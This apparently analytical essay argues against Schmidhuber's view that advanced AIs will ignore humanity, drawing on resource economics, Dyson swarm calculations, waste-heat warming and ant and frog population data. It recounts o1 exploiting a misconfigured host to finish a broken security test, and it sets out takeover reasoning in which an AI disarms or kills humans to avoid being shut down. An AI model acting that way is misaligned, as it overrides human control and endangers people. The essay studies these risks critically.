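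A complete Starmind constellation of a million AI1 satellites would have 150 gigawatts of computing power, about three times the average electricity use of all data centres in 2024. But it would stay close to the Earth and depend on it, so it would not be the move into space that Schmidhuber describes. The satellites would orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. They would work for customers on the ground, and every replacement would have to come from factories on the Earth.

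## Whether expansion into space would leave Earth alone

The sixth step of Schmidhuber's argument is that AIs will go where most of the energy and matter are. He treats this as good news for people, but it is good news only if AIs that go elsewhere also stop using Earth's energy and matter. AIs are usually expected to expand into space because they will want more resources, and Earth has resources too.

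### The motive for leaving

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable AI will want resources, whatever its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess. It needs computing power to choose its moves and money to pay for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also prefer to get these things sooner, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from taking them. In 2012 Bostrom refined the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as energy, matter and safety from interference.

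This thesis is the best support for Schmidhuber's sixth step. But the chess robot has no reason to prefer metal from asteroids to metal from the Earth, except that one may be easier to get.

Suppose a robot can earn an AI 5 units a year on an asteroid and 3 units a year on Earth. If the AI has only ten robots, it will send them all to asteroids. But if it can build and run more robots for 1 unit a year each, it will send robots to both places, because each one on Earth still makes a profit of 2 units a year. Higher returns in space therefore protect Earth only while robots are scarce, and Schmidhuber expects robot factories to copy themselves, which would end that scarcity.

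Nate Soares makes a similar point in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that an AI could use both the Sun and the biosphere for energy, so its decision to burn the biosphere should depend only on whether living things contain more energy than it would spend extracting it.

An AI might also have a modest goal that a few gigawatts would satisfy. Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (September 2024) that companies would keep building AIs after making one like that. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argued, the company would call it a failure and build another.

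Yudkowsky also described a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model was supposed to break into a server, but a bug had kept the server from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a badly configured control program on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed out the secret text. Yudkowsky thinks that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them this persistent. The test is good evidence that o1 persists at a task, but not that it sought unlimited resources. His point about competition is stronger, because one AI that seeks all the sunlight is enough to cause the problem, even if the others are satisfied with less.

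### Tipler's emigrants and Moravec's wildlife

The physicist Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, agrees with Schmidhuber. He sees no reason for violence between humans and AIs, because humans can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe. He predicts that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He compares them with the first humans, who came from the East African Rift Valley. Almost all of us left, he writes, and he suggests that no one wants to go back to what is now a terrible desert.

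The Rift Valley comparison weakens Schmidhuber's claim. Millions of people live in the valley, much of it is good farmland, and some descendants of the people who left wanted it back. In 1904 the British colonial government moved Maasai herders out of the central part of the valley to make room for European settlers, although Europeans already had land on several other continents.

Tipler also suggests that AIs may take apart planets such as Mars. He doesn't explain why they would spare the Earth, which has much more rock and metal than Mars. He expects the Sun to destroy the Earth eventually and the remaining humans to survive as computer programs, so he promises the survival of minds rather than of the planet.

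The roboticist Hans Moravec also expected machines to move their factories into space, but he thought this could become dangerous for people. In a 1995 Wired interview with Charles Platt, extracted in Elon University's database of predictions, he predicted that companies would send robots to the asteroid belt to find cheap materials and avoid regulations. At first their owners on Earth would stay in charge. Then one of the companies would go out of business and leave its research division running unsupervised in space. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

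These machines would compete and evolve quickly. In Platt's summary, they would soon turn all the local material into more machines and use all the available solar energy, which would be a big problem for the comfortable, retired humans on Earth. Moravec expected few wars among the robots, because fighting wastes energy and a third robot can consume the wreckage.

Moravec and Schmidhuber both imagine many kinds of machines competing in space for sunlight and metal. Schmidhuber concludes that these machines will be too busy to bother people. In Moravec's version, they use up what is nearby and need more. Moravec's outcome follows more naturally from competition, because rivals can take any resource a machine leaves unused.

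### Growing on the ground first

Even if AIs eventually expand into space, as Schmidhuber expects, they would have to start on Earth, where the chip factories, mines and power stations are. They would get nearly all their resources from Earth for years or decades.

Solar cells supplying all of today's energy would cover a third of 1 per cent of Earth's land. If AIs doubled the number of cells every year, the cells would cover 85 per cent of the land in eight years. The AIs would need farmland long before they had any large industry in space.

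AIs could also burn the biosphere. Soares recalls calculating years ago that a square metre of living things contains about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. This is about right for land. All living things together would release around 2 × 10²² joules if burned. The Sun gives off that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so AIs with factories around the Sun would gain almost nothing from it. But it is about 30 years' worth of human energy use, which would be very valuable to AIs still building their first large factories.

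So the Earth is worth most to AIs at the beginning, when they have the fewest alternatives. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is both more plausible and more important than anything AIs might later build around the Sun, as he wrote in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*.

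### Waste heat

Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how much this would warm a planet whose energy use kept growing. Human energy use, spread over the whole surface of the Earth, now comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre of sunlight. To make as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, energy use would have to double

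log₂(238 / 0.04) = log₂ 5,950 ≈ 12.5 times

At one doubling a year, that takes twelve and a half years. If only data centres' energy use doubled each year and everything else stayed the same, it would take about nine years longer.

The planet would become dangerous for people sooner than that. A warm surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the average temperature would settle at about

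T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^¼

where T is in kelvins, Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, and 288 kelvins, or 15°C, is roughly the present average.

| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4°C |
| 7 | 5 | 1.5°C |
| 9 | 20 | 6°C |
| 10 | 41 | 12°C |
| 12 | 164 | 40°C |
| 12.5 | 238 | 54°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6°C could cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans. At about 42°C, the planet could start to lose its oceans to space. People would notice little for the first five years but would face a catastrophe after nine or ten.

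The oceans would delay some of this warming by several years, because they take time to heat up. But the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that could add to the warming. Balbi and Lingam applied it to the waste heat expected in the United States and western Europe in 2100 and got 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54°C.

Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. They warm the planet only by absorbing sunlight that it would otherwise have reflected. Even so, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C.

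Balbi and Lingam list a move into space as one way a growing civilization could survive the heat, which fits Schmidhuber's prediction about where the machines will go. But computer chips keep working at temperatures that would kill people, so an AI that was indifferent to humans would stay until cooling its machines became too expensive. At one doubling a year, if that happened after twelve doublings and people were in serious danger after nine, the AI would leave three years too late.

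### Collectors around the Sun

AIs in space could harm Earth by intercepting sunlight that would otherwise reach it. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization could take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into useful energy, and a tenth of that energy is used to lift material off the planet. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, that lifts about a million tonnes a year. Half of the material is suitable for mirrors, which weigh about 4 kilograms per square metre. One square kilometre of panels therefore provides enough material for roughly 135 square kilometres of mirrors every year. The machines need five years to make the mirrors and put them into orbit. The mirrors then power the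 next round, which is several hundred times larger.

About six rounds are enough. In the model, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass disappears in the final four years. People on Earth would see little change in sunlight for more than 25 years and would then lose it very quickly.

The main uncertainty is when anyone could begin, because the plan depends on machines that do all the mining, building and repairs without human help. Armstrong and Sandberg expected humans to have such technology within the next few millennia.

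Their mirrors have the same total area as a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. If they never overlapped, they would catch all the light. If they moved in random orbits and often shaded each other, they would catch a share of

1 − e^(−A/4πR²)

according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), where A is the total area of the collectors and R is their distance from the Sun. With Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors, this comes to 63 per cent. The Earth would keep a little over a third of its sunlight, or 5 per cent if the AIs built three times as many.

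Soares expects the Earth to freeze if an AI encloses the Sun in a swarm of solar collectors. It might not get as cold as he thinks, because the swarm would have to give off its waste heat as infrared radiation, and some of that would reach the Earth. But plants can't grow on infrared from collectors at a few hundred degrees, so harvests would fail even if the planet stayed warm.

A swarm of energy collectors could form without anyone planning it. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that a swarm could grow out of the increasing energy needs of many independent groups. That would fit Schmidhuber's trillions of types of AIs. The swarm could darken the Earth even if each type added only a few collectors that made no visible difference by themselves.

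AIs could instead put the collectors outside the Earth's orbit, where they wouldn't block its sunlight, but their inner sides would still radiate heat towards the planet and warm it. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) describes a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun that would keep this warming below 3°C and turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity. Universe Today's headline, *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, doesn't apply to this design.

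But sparing the Earth in this way would take much more material for each unit of power. Peters's sphere would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40 per cent of the mass of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors would need only slightly more material and would supply about eight times as much power. The comparison is rough because the two designs use different technology, but the main reason for the difference is that a sphere at Peters's distance has 30 times the area of one at Mercury's.

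Some AIs might want the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* calls it the most "nutritious" thing nearby, because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and mass stores energy. An AI that took the Sun apart to use its material more slowly than the Sun does would end life on Earth no matter where it put its collectors.

### The price of sparing the Earth

A solution that takes fewer resources is to build the swarm close to the Sun and leave a gap for the Earth's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI for the Earth's tiny share of the sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send you the money just because he is rich. Similarly, a gap would leave an AI with slightly less energy for its goals, and it wouldn't accept even a tiny loss for something it didn't care about.

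The gap would let out more light than this, at least in a simple swarm, because the Sun is a disc in our sky and not a point. A swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres wide for the whole disc to stay visible from everywhere on Earth. That would let out about 1/70,000 of the Sun's light, 30,000 times as much as the Earth receives. AIs could catch most of the light that missed the Earth with more collectors farther out. They would also have to keep the gap in line with the Earth, by turning each collector edge-on as it passed between the planet and the Sun.

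For AIs that want to spread beyond the solar system, losing time could matter more than losing sunlight, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to 13 billion light years away. Each year of delay reduces that distance by about one light year.

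| What the AIs would give up | Cost |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on the Earth | 1/2,200,000,000 of the Sun's output |
| A simple gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance | 1/70,000 of the Sun's output |
| 100 watts for each of eight billion people | 1/500,000,000,000,000 of the Sun's output |
| One year's delay | 1/4,000,000,000 of the galaxies within reach |
| One month's delay | 1/50,000,000,000 of the galaxies within reach |

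The third row comes from Yudkowsky, who uses it to argue that the size of the solar system hardly matters. Keeping people alive would take only a small part of the sunlight that already falls on the Earth, so whether an AI did so would depend on whether it wanted to.

People probably could not buy their sunlight from a superintelligence, because it would trade with them only if they could make something more valuable with that sunlight than it could. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 hours to 45. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that the stronger country takes the weaker one's land.

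### Slight concern

Yudkowsky's argument applies to AIs that don't care about people at all. Christiano thinks such indifference is not the most likely case. He estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain.

A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Humans spend far more than that on many things they don't care much about, such as protecting remote environments or honouring gods most other people don't believe in. Christiano expects AIs' preferences to be as messy as humans', and he sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that made it.

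A commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrated the idea with numbers. Suppose an AI gains 1,000 points from each star it uses and loses 1 point for each living human it kills. Killing all eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, as many as it would gain from eight million stars. The AI would give up the whole solar system to avoid that loss, but it would give people only what they needed to survive.

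Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. He doubts this would save the people alive now, because the AI might prefer an improved copy. He compares this with people who set out to protect nature but would change it to reduce the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about actual humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share human values completely.

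An AI that didn't care about people could still expect someone else to reward it for keeping them alive. It might one day meet aliens who wanted humans to survive. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation, where a more powerful civilization was testing how it treated the weak. If it sees one chance in a million of a reward that would increase its resources by a thousandth, the expected reward is a billionth of its resources, about 50 times what it would lose from a month's delay.

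This argument is weakened by the fact that an AI can also imagine being paid to kill humans. However, as Redwood Research points out in its post, it is hard to see why anyone would pay to have a powerless group killed.

### Estimates of how many people would die

In a 2025 Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if AIs took over against their developers' intentions, about half of all people would die, on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. Christiano had earlier said that a takeover was about 50 per cent likely to involve billions of deaths. These estimates all assume a takeover, so they are not estimates of the overall risk of dying from AI.

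Greenblatt thinks that industrial growth would kill everyone if AIs had no reason to keep people alive. He gives an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a slight reason, and about an 85 per cent chance that a slight reason would be enough, so the chance that people survive the growth is roughly 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent. He raises this a little because AIs might not want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity.

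The result depends almost entirely on the first of these numbers, the chance of even slight concern or outside payment. The reader who suggested the example with the stars put that chance at only 10 to 15 per cent, which lowers the chance of surviving to about 11 per cent. No experiment can yet show which estimate is more accurate, and Greenblatt describes his post as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

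An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not help them. It might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it. It might also never get round to helping, as people and organizations often fail to do things that are easy but low priority.

Competition is the most worrying problem for Schmidhuber's argument, because he expects many competing AIs. A united civilization would lose almost nothing by delaying its expansion for a month. But if two rivals each double their factories every year, the one that starts a month earlier always has 6 per cent more, which could decide a war. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Greenblatt also expects many deaths from the takeover itself, since killing people might make it easier, and slight concern for humans wouldn't prevent that.

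People could survive and still lose the Earth. Greenblatt thinks preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of AIs' resources, but keeping people in shelters would take even less, and keeping them only as computer programs might take a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for people might choose shelters or programs instead.

### Why indifference is not enough

The disagreement comes down to two numbers. Let c be the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing the Earth, and w the largest share it would give up to keep people alive there. The AI spares the Earth if w is greater than c. The vast resources in space make c extremely small, so Schmidhuber is right that they could help people. But if an AI is completely indifferent to people and nobody offers it anything in return, w is zero, and it won't spare the Earth if doing so means losing any resources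 at all.

Schmidhuber's argument relies on AIs losing interest in people, but that interest is one of the few reasons his theory gives them to accept this loss. A curious AI that still found people a tenth as rich a subject as its favourite might do about 1/2,000 as much research on them. If it were willing to use a similar share of its resources to keep them available, that share would cover the loss from a year's delay two million times over. It might be satisfied with archives or a small group of survivors, but it would at least have some reason to leave the Earth alone.

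If trillions of types of AI compete and nobody enforces any rules, one that leaves a gap for the Earth's sunlight won't protect the Earth, because another will fill the gap. But if the AIs respect property and keep their agreements, a small group that cares about people could buy the Earth's share of the sunlight from the others. If the price covered only the sunlight itself, the group would need to own only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

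## Whether it is safe to be ignored: the comparison with ants and frogs

The last step of Schmidhuber's argument is that humans are mostly safe from AIs that have no interest in them. He compares this to how people treat animals that don't interest them. He told BCG that being smarter than ants doesn't mean you are going to kill them, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. He made the same point to The Hindu about frogs, which are still plentiful.

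He also argues from similarity: since beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, AIs will deal with AIs and leave humans alone.

The comparison is reassuring only if ants and frogs are doing well and AIs have no more reason to harm humans than humans have to harm ants.

### Counting the ants

Schmidhuber was repeating a popular claim about the ants' weight. Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, found little evidence for it. They combined 489 studies in which biologists had counted ants in leaf litter, traps and treetops, and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive. The carbon in the ants' bodies weighs about 12 million tonnes, about a fifth of the 60 million tonnes in human bodies, although there are 2.5 million ants for each person.

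Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, got a similar result from a separate collection of data. They estimated that all the insects, mites and similar animals in the soil have a dry weight of about 200 million tonnes, and that ants make up about a tenth of this. Roughly half of an animal's dry weight is carbon, so the ants contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon.

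Both figures could be too low. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, point out that most counts of ants in trees come from insecticide sprayed from the ground, which misses the upper branches. When researchers in Borneo sprayed every layer of the forest, they found 806 ants per square metre instead of 40. But biologists may prefer to sample undisturbed places, which would make the estimate too high. Schmidhuber's claim could still be right, and ants are abundant even if they weigh only a fifth as much as humanity.

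Nobody has counted ants worldwide for long enough to know whether they are becoming rarer. *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025) used DNA to estimate how ant populations in Fiji had changed. Of the species that live only there, 79 per cent are in decline. The decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the last 300 years. Species that cope badly with disturbed land have declined most, while ants that came to the islands recently are spreading. According to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*, the researchers can't identify the exact cause, but the evidence suggests that people are responsible. Island species are unusually vulnerable, so ants elsewhere may be doing better.

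### Counting the frogs

Frogs are a worse example for Schmidhuber than ants. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues, 2023) is the latest complete worldwide assessment of amphibians, most of which are frogs. More than 1,000 experts helped to assess 8,011 species. Of those with enough data, 40.7 per cent are threatened with extinction, up from 37.9 per cent in 1980. Amphibians are the most threatened class of vertebrates. Biologists have confirmed 37 extinctions, and the total could be as high as 222 if the species that nobody has seen for decades are also extinct.

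Almost none of this happened because people wanted to get rid of frogs. Farming affects 77 per cent of the threatened species, logging and plant harvesting 53 per cent, and roads, buildings and other infrastructure 40 per cent. Climate change and disease each affect 29 per cent. Many species face several threats at once. Disease did the most damage between 1980 and 2004, mainly through a fungus that people probably spread by shipping live amphibians around the world. Since then, climate change and habitat loss have pushed more species towards extinction than disease.

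The desert rain frog lives in the sand along the west coast of South Africa and Namibia. The IUCN Amphibian Specialist Group's *Updated IUCN Red List assessments improve amphibian conservation knowledge across key regions* reports that biologists moved it from "near threatened" to "vulnerable" because of diamond mines and planned energy projects, including one to make hydrogen from renewable power. They expect industry to affect up to two-thirds of its range in Namibia within 20 years. The engineers have nothing against the frog, but it lives where they want to build. Schmidhuber's critics fear something similar from AIs that need energy.

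Schmidhuber conceded that people have wiped out many species by accident, but added that at least there won't be a silly conflict like the ones in Schwarzenegger films. That may be true, but accidental extinction is just as permanent as deliberate extinction.

Frogs have also benefited from people who take an interest in them. Since 1980, 120 amphibian species have moved into a safer category. Luedtke and colleagues credit conservation work for 63 of these improvements, nearly all through protecting or restoring habitat, while the other 57 species recovered without help. Far more changes, 788, were for the worse, but the conservation effort has also been small. Amphibians make up a quarter of threatened vertebrates but receive only 3.4 per cent of the money for vertebrate conservation, according to Down To Earth's *Amphibians see steep global decline*.

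### What "lots of frogs" leaves out

When Schmidhuber says there are lots of frogs, he is talking about frogs as a group. People who ask whether AI will kill them usually want to know whether they and most other people will survive and whether they will have a life worth living, not just whether some humans will be left.

A group can survive while most of its members disappear. *Circling the drain* reports fewer than 700 recorded extinctions of vertebrate species in the last 520 years, including species that now exist only in captivity, or about 1 per cent of known species. The same article puts the total weight of vertebrates 11,000 years ago, when nearly all of them were wild, at about 300 million tonnes. In 2015 the total was 1,850 million tonnes, of which wild vertebrates made up 1 per cent. The weight of wild vertebrates has therefore fallen by about 94 per cent, although the 2015 figure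 leaves out birds, amphibians and seals.

*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reached a similar figure by a different method, using DNA to reconstruct the past populations of 139 living species of large animals. It found that large animals' numbers and total weight had fallen by 92 to 95 per cent over 50,000 years, and that the spread of humans explains the timing better than climate change does. If humanity shrank by the same proportion, there would be more than seven billion fewer people. Between 400 and 640 million would remain, so Schmidhuber could still say that there were lots of humans out there.

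Large numbers don't guarantee tolerable lives either. Farm animals and pets made up 76 per cent of the weight of vertebrates in 2015, which makes them very successful by Schmidhuber's measure, but most farm animals live where people put them and die young. People don't ignore farm animals, and Schmidhuber doesn't expect AIs to have any use for humans, but the example still shows that the total weight of a species is a poor measure of its welfare.

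Ants probably need very little from people beyond undisturbed soil. Humans could have food and shelter and still lose their homes, their freedom and any say in what happens to them. Schmidhuber doesn't promise that people will stay in control, and his comparison with ants doesn't show how they would live if they lost it.

### How humans differ from ants as animals

Humans are also easier to wipe out by accident than ants are. Biologists have named more than 15,700 species and subspecies of ants, so some can die out while others take their place, as is happening in Fiji. There is only one species of human. A common frog lays more than a thousand eggs at a time, whereas a woman usually has a few children over many years.

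According to *Measuring the Meltdown*, the two most common signs that a species is at risk are a large body and a small range. Large animals tend to breed slowly, so their populations take longer to recover. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* found that in this dry forest region of Brazil, the weight of medium-sized and large mammals at a typical site has fallen from about 390 to 90 kilograms, and the largest species have suffered most. Humans are large animals too. An ant colony can live under a solar panel or beside a factory wall, but eight billion people need enormous areas of farmland and a climate suitable for crops.

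Humans do much better on the other sign, because they live on every continent and can survive in deserts and the Arctic. They can also store food, build shelters and move when conditions change. These abilities make accidental extinction less likely, but they would do less to save most people, because cities depend on harvests, fuel and transport that an AI's industry could disrupt.

### Rivals with different goals

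Schmidhuber's similarity argument is a good description of what people pay attention to, since most people think far more about other people than about frogs. The argument is worse at predicting whom they harm, because people can do great damage to animals they never think about.

Schmidhuber's argument depends on what he means by the shared goals that can turn others into enemies. Two doctors who both want to end malaria have no reason to fight, but two farmers who want the same field do, even if one wants to grow wheat on it and the other wants to build a golf course. Agents with very different final goals tend to need the same things, such as energy and materials, so AIs can be rivals of humans without resembling them.

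Farmers and wild animals are rivals of this kind, since both need land and water. Livestock now takes up more than a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. In Kenya's rangelands, sheep and goat numbers rose by 76 per cent between 1977 and 2016, while 18 common wild species declined by an average of 68 per cent, according to *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya*. This doesn't prove that the sheep and goats drove out the wildlife, and cattle numbers fell by a quarter in the same period. But having no final goal in common with the herders didn't protect the wild animals.

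Schmidhuber could answer that AIs in space will want metal and sunlight, while humans want air, water and soil. But AIs would start on Earth, where they and humans both use electricity, land and factories. Human needs overlap much less with those of ants, which mostly want leaves, seeds, other insects and a place to dig.

Even if AIs compete mainly with each other, their conflicts could harm everyone nearby. Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique lost more than 90 per cent of its large mammals during the civil war that ended in 1992 and the poaching that followed. The soldiers were fighting each other, but they also killed the animals for meat and ivory.

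### Humans as a threat

Ants and frogs are convenient examples because they can do very little to people. People are less likely to ignore animals that get in their way. They had killed every wolf in Britain by the end of the 18th century, mainly because wolves ate sheep and deer. Many people also hated wolves, but the wolves could have been wiped out without that hatred.

Humans could get in an AI's way much more seriously than a wolf. They can switch off machines, bomb data centres and pass laws against AIs. They can also build another AI with different goals, which might be the greatest danger to the first one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that a superintelligence would "almost inevitably" see humans as a threat for reasons like these. Even if its creators had no plans to shut it down, they could change their minds,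 or a government or a group of activists could intervene. People might also wreck the power stations and networks it runs on through incompetence. The AI's safest course would be to gain control over humanity, and it could conclude this without malice.

A simple calculation shows how strong this motive could be. Let p be the chance that people will permanently stop the AI, V the value it places on everything it could otherwise achieve, and k what it would lose by making people unable to stop it. If it gives no weight to what happens to people, it will disarm them whenever

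p × V > k

Suppose p is one in a million. The AI would then give up as much as a millionth of what it hopes to achieve in order to remove the threat. That is at least a thousand times what Christiano thinks an AI would gain in resources by killing everyone. So even if a slight concern for humans is enough to stop an AI from taking their sunlight, it might not be enough to make the AI tolerate their weapons.

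An AI could disarm people without killing them by taking over the chip factories, weapons and power grids. It would probably choose a method like that if it cared even slightly about people. A completely indifferent AI would choose whichever method was most reliable and took the fewest resources, which might be killing people, since that would stop them from building a rival AI.

"Almost inevitably" is too strong, however. Developers might manage to train an AI to accept being switched off, and an AI whose task ends next week wouldn't care what people do next year. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself points out that an AI with many copies might not mind losing one of them, so a civilization of AIs spread over many machines would have less to fear from an off switch.

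Humans would also become less of a threat as AIs grew more powerful. Once AIs had factories throughout the solar system, humans might be as harmless to them as ants are to us, and p would be close to zero. Schmidhuber's comparison fits that stage best. The dangerous period comes earlier, when AIs could defeat humanity but humans could still threaten them.

### Negotiating with AIs

Humans also have advantages that ants lack, most obviously language. People who expect AIs to have no use for humans often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is mainly because we can't explain to ants what we want, and not, as these people assume, because ants have nothing to offer or because we could simply take it. Ants could do a lot of useful work for us, such as cleaning narrow pipes or keeping other insects out of a house. If you could offer the ants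 in your kitchen a spoonful of sugar a week to stay outside, you might well do it, because it would be less trouble than poisoning them.

Humans and AIs could make such agreements. At first people would have a lot to offer, because AIs would still need them to run mines, factories and power stations. People could also promise not to attack the AIs or build rivals to them. AIs might prefer an agreement even to a war they were sure to win, if the war would damage things they wanted.

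This advantage could disappear in time. Once robots do every job better and more cheaply, people's work will be worth little to an AI. Humanity would also find it hard to keep its promises, because a small group could break them by building a new AI in secret. If the AIs ask people to give up their weapons and chip factories as proof of good faith, and people agree, they will have no way to make the AIs keep their side of the agreement. An early agreement would therefore protect people for long only if the AIs valued keeping their word, or if other AIs would punish them for breaking it.

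Unlike ants, humans have also left a clear record of what they want, in millions of books about what they love and fear. An AI that had read them wouldn't harm people through ignorance, as people have harmed species they never discovered. But knowing what people want wouldn't make the AI want it too. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this with an introvert who fully understands why other people enjoy a big party but still doesn't want to go.

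### If ants had designed humans

The most important difference is that people are building the AIs, whereas ants had no influence on how humans turned out. Conitzer imagines that they did in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter written as memoirs by humans whose purpose is to serve ants.

In one memoir, humans take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so they can release the animals next to ant colonies and spear the anteaters at the last moment. Some ants get eaten. In another, humans may do only things that ants can understand. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop a medicine, and many colonies collapse. In a third, humans treat the anthill as sacred and spread through the galaxy to defend it, while the ants remain on Earth, unchanged.

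Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory. The ants can only give instructions in terms of food, nests and predators, which can't describe most of what humans can do. He thinks people could have the same trouble with a superintelligence, whose options might be just as far beyond human understanding.

The comparison with ants may be too pessimistic, since humans can understand that a plan would kill them even if they can't follow how it works. Ants couldn't understand even that much about an anteater farm. But this ability would help people only if the AI told them the truth about its plans and stopped when they objected. Such an AI would have to pay close attention to humans, so they would lose the protection that Schmidhuber expects from AIs' lack of interest in them.

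## Whether future AIs would be driven by curiosity at all

Schmidhuber's argument starts with the claim that advanced AIs will set their own goals out of curiosity. But people are building the AIs and so will decide what they want, at least at first. If the AIs turn out not to be curious, his account of what will interest them, and when they will get bored with it, no longer applies.

### Freedom and intelligence

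In his BBVA talk, Schmidhuber said that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as AIs that have it. If he is right, anyone who wants the smartest possible AI will have to give it that freedom.

There is a good argument that future AIs would be driven by curiosity. A learner gains nothing from tasks that are too easy or far too hard, and a teacher often can't tell which tasks are at the right level. A learner that picks its own experiments can stay at that level, and can keep learning when its teachers have nothing left to teach. In his 2017 essay for Scientific American, Schmidhuber described AIs that earn rewards by inventing problems they couldn't solve before and then solving them.

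But the argument only supports letting an AI choose what to practise. AlphaZero generated its own training games and became far better at chess than any human, while its final goal remained the one its programmers had set, which was to win. A company could likewise build an AI that sets itself thousands of new problems a day, all to serve the company's aims.

Schmidhuber argues that companies sell what buyers think is good for them. This is also a reason to doubt that companies will sell free AIs, since most buyers want an AI that does their work. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined teaching a robot to assemble a smartphone. The robot copies him, then finds faster ways of doing the job by itself. "And finally I stop his learning algorithm", he said, and he then imagined making a million copies to sell. A robot that has stopped learning can't make compression progress, so none of those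 copies would be curious in his sense.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, wants to build an AI scientist with no goals. According to Fortune (2026), his "Scientist AI" would be designed to understand the world, not to act in it. It would give truthful answers based on probabilities, without trying to please or persuade anyone. Schmidhuber's argument gives reason to doubt that such an AI could keep up with one that runs its own experiments, but nobody has yet compared highly capable versions of the two.

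### Curiosity as a means

An AI can also seek knowledge without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose an AI wants only metal. One asteroid is certain to yield 100 tonnes. Another has a one-in-four chance of yielding 300 tonnes and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth 75 tonnes on average. With no further information, the AI mines the first. If a probe could tell it in advance what the second contains, it could expect

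¼ × 300 + ¾ × 100 = 150 tonnes

The information is worth 50 tonnes, so the AI would give up any smaller amount to get it. Almost any goal gives an agent reasons like this to explore, so a superintelligence would very probably do a lot of research whatever its goal.

An AI that needed metal would study people too, to learn what they might build, how they would react to its plans and how it could persuade or stop them. This could look just like the early fascination that Schmidhuber predicts. But the AI would ignore anything about people that didn't affect its supply of metal, such as their music or their dead languages.

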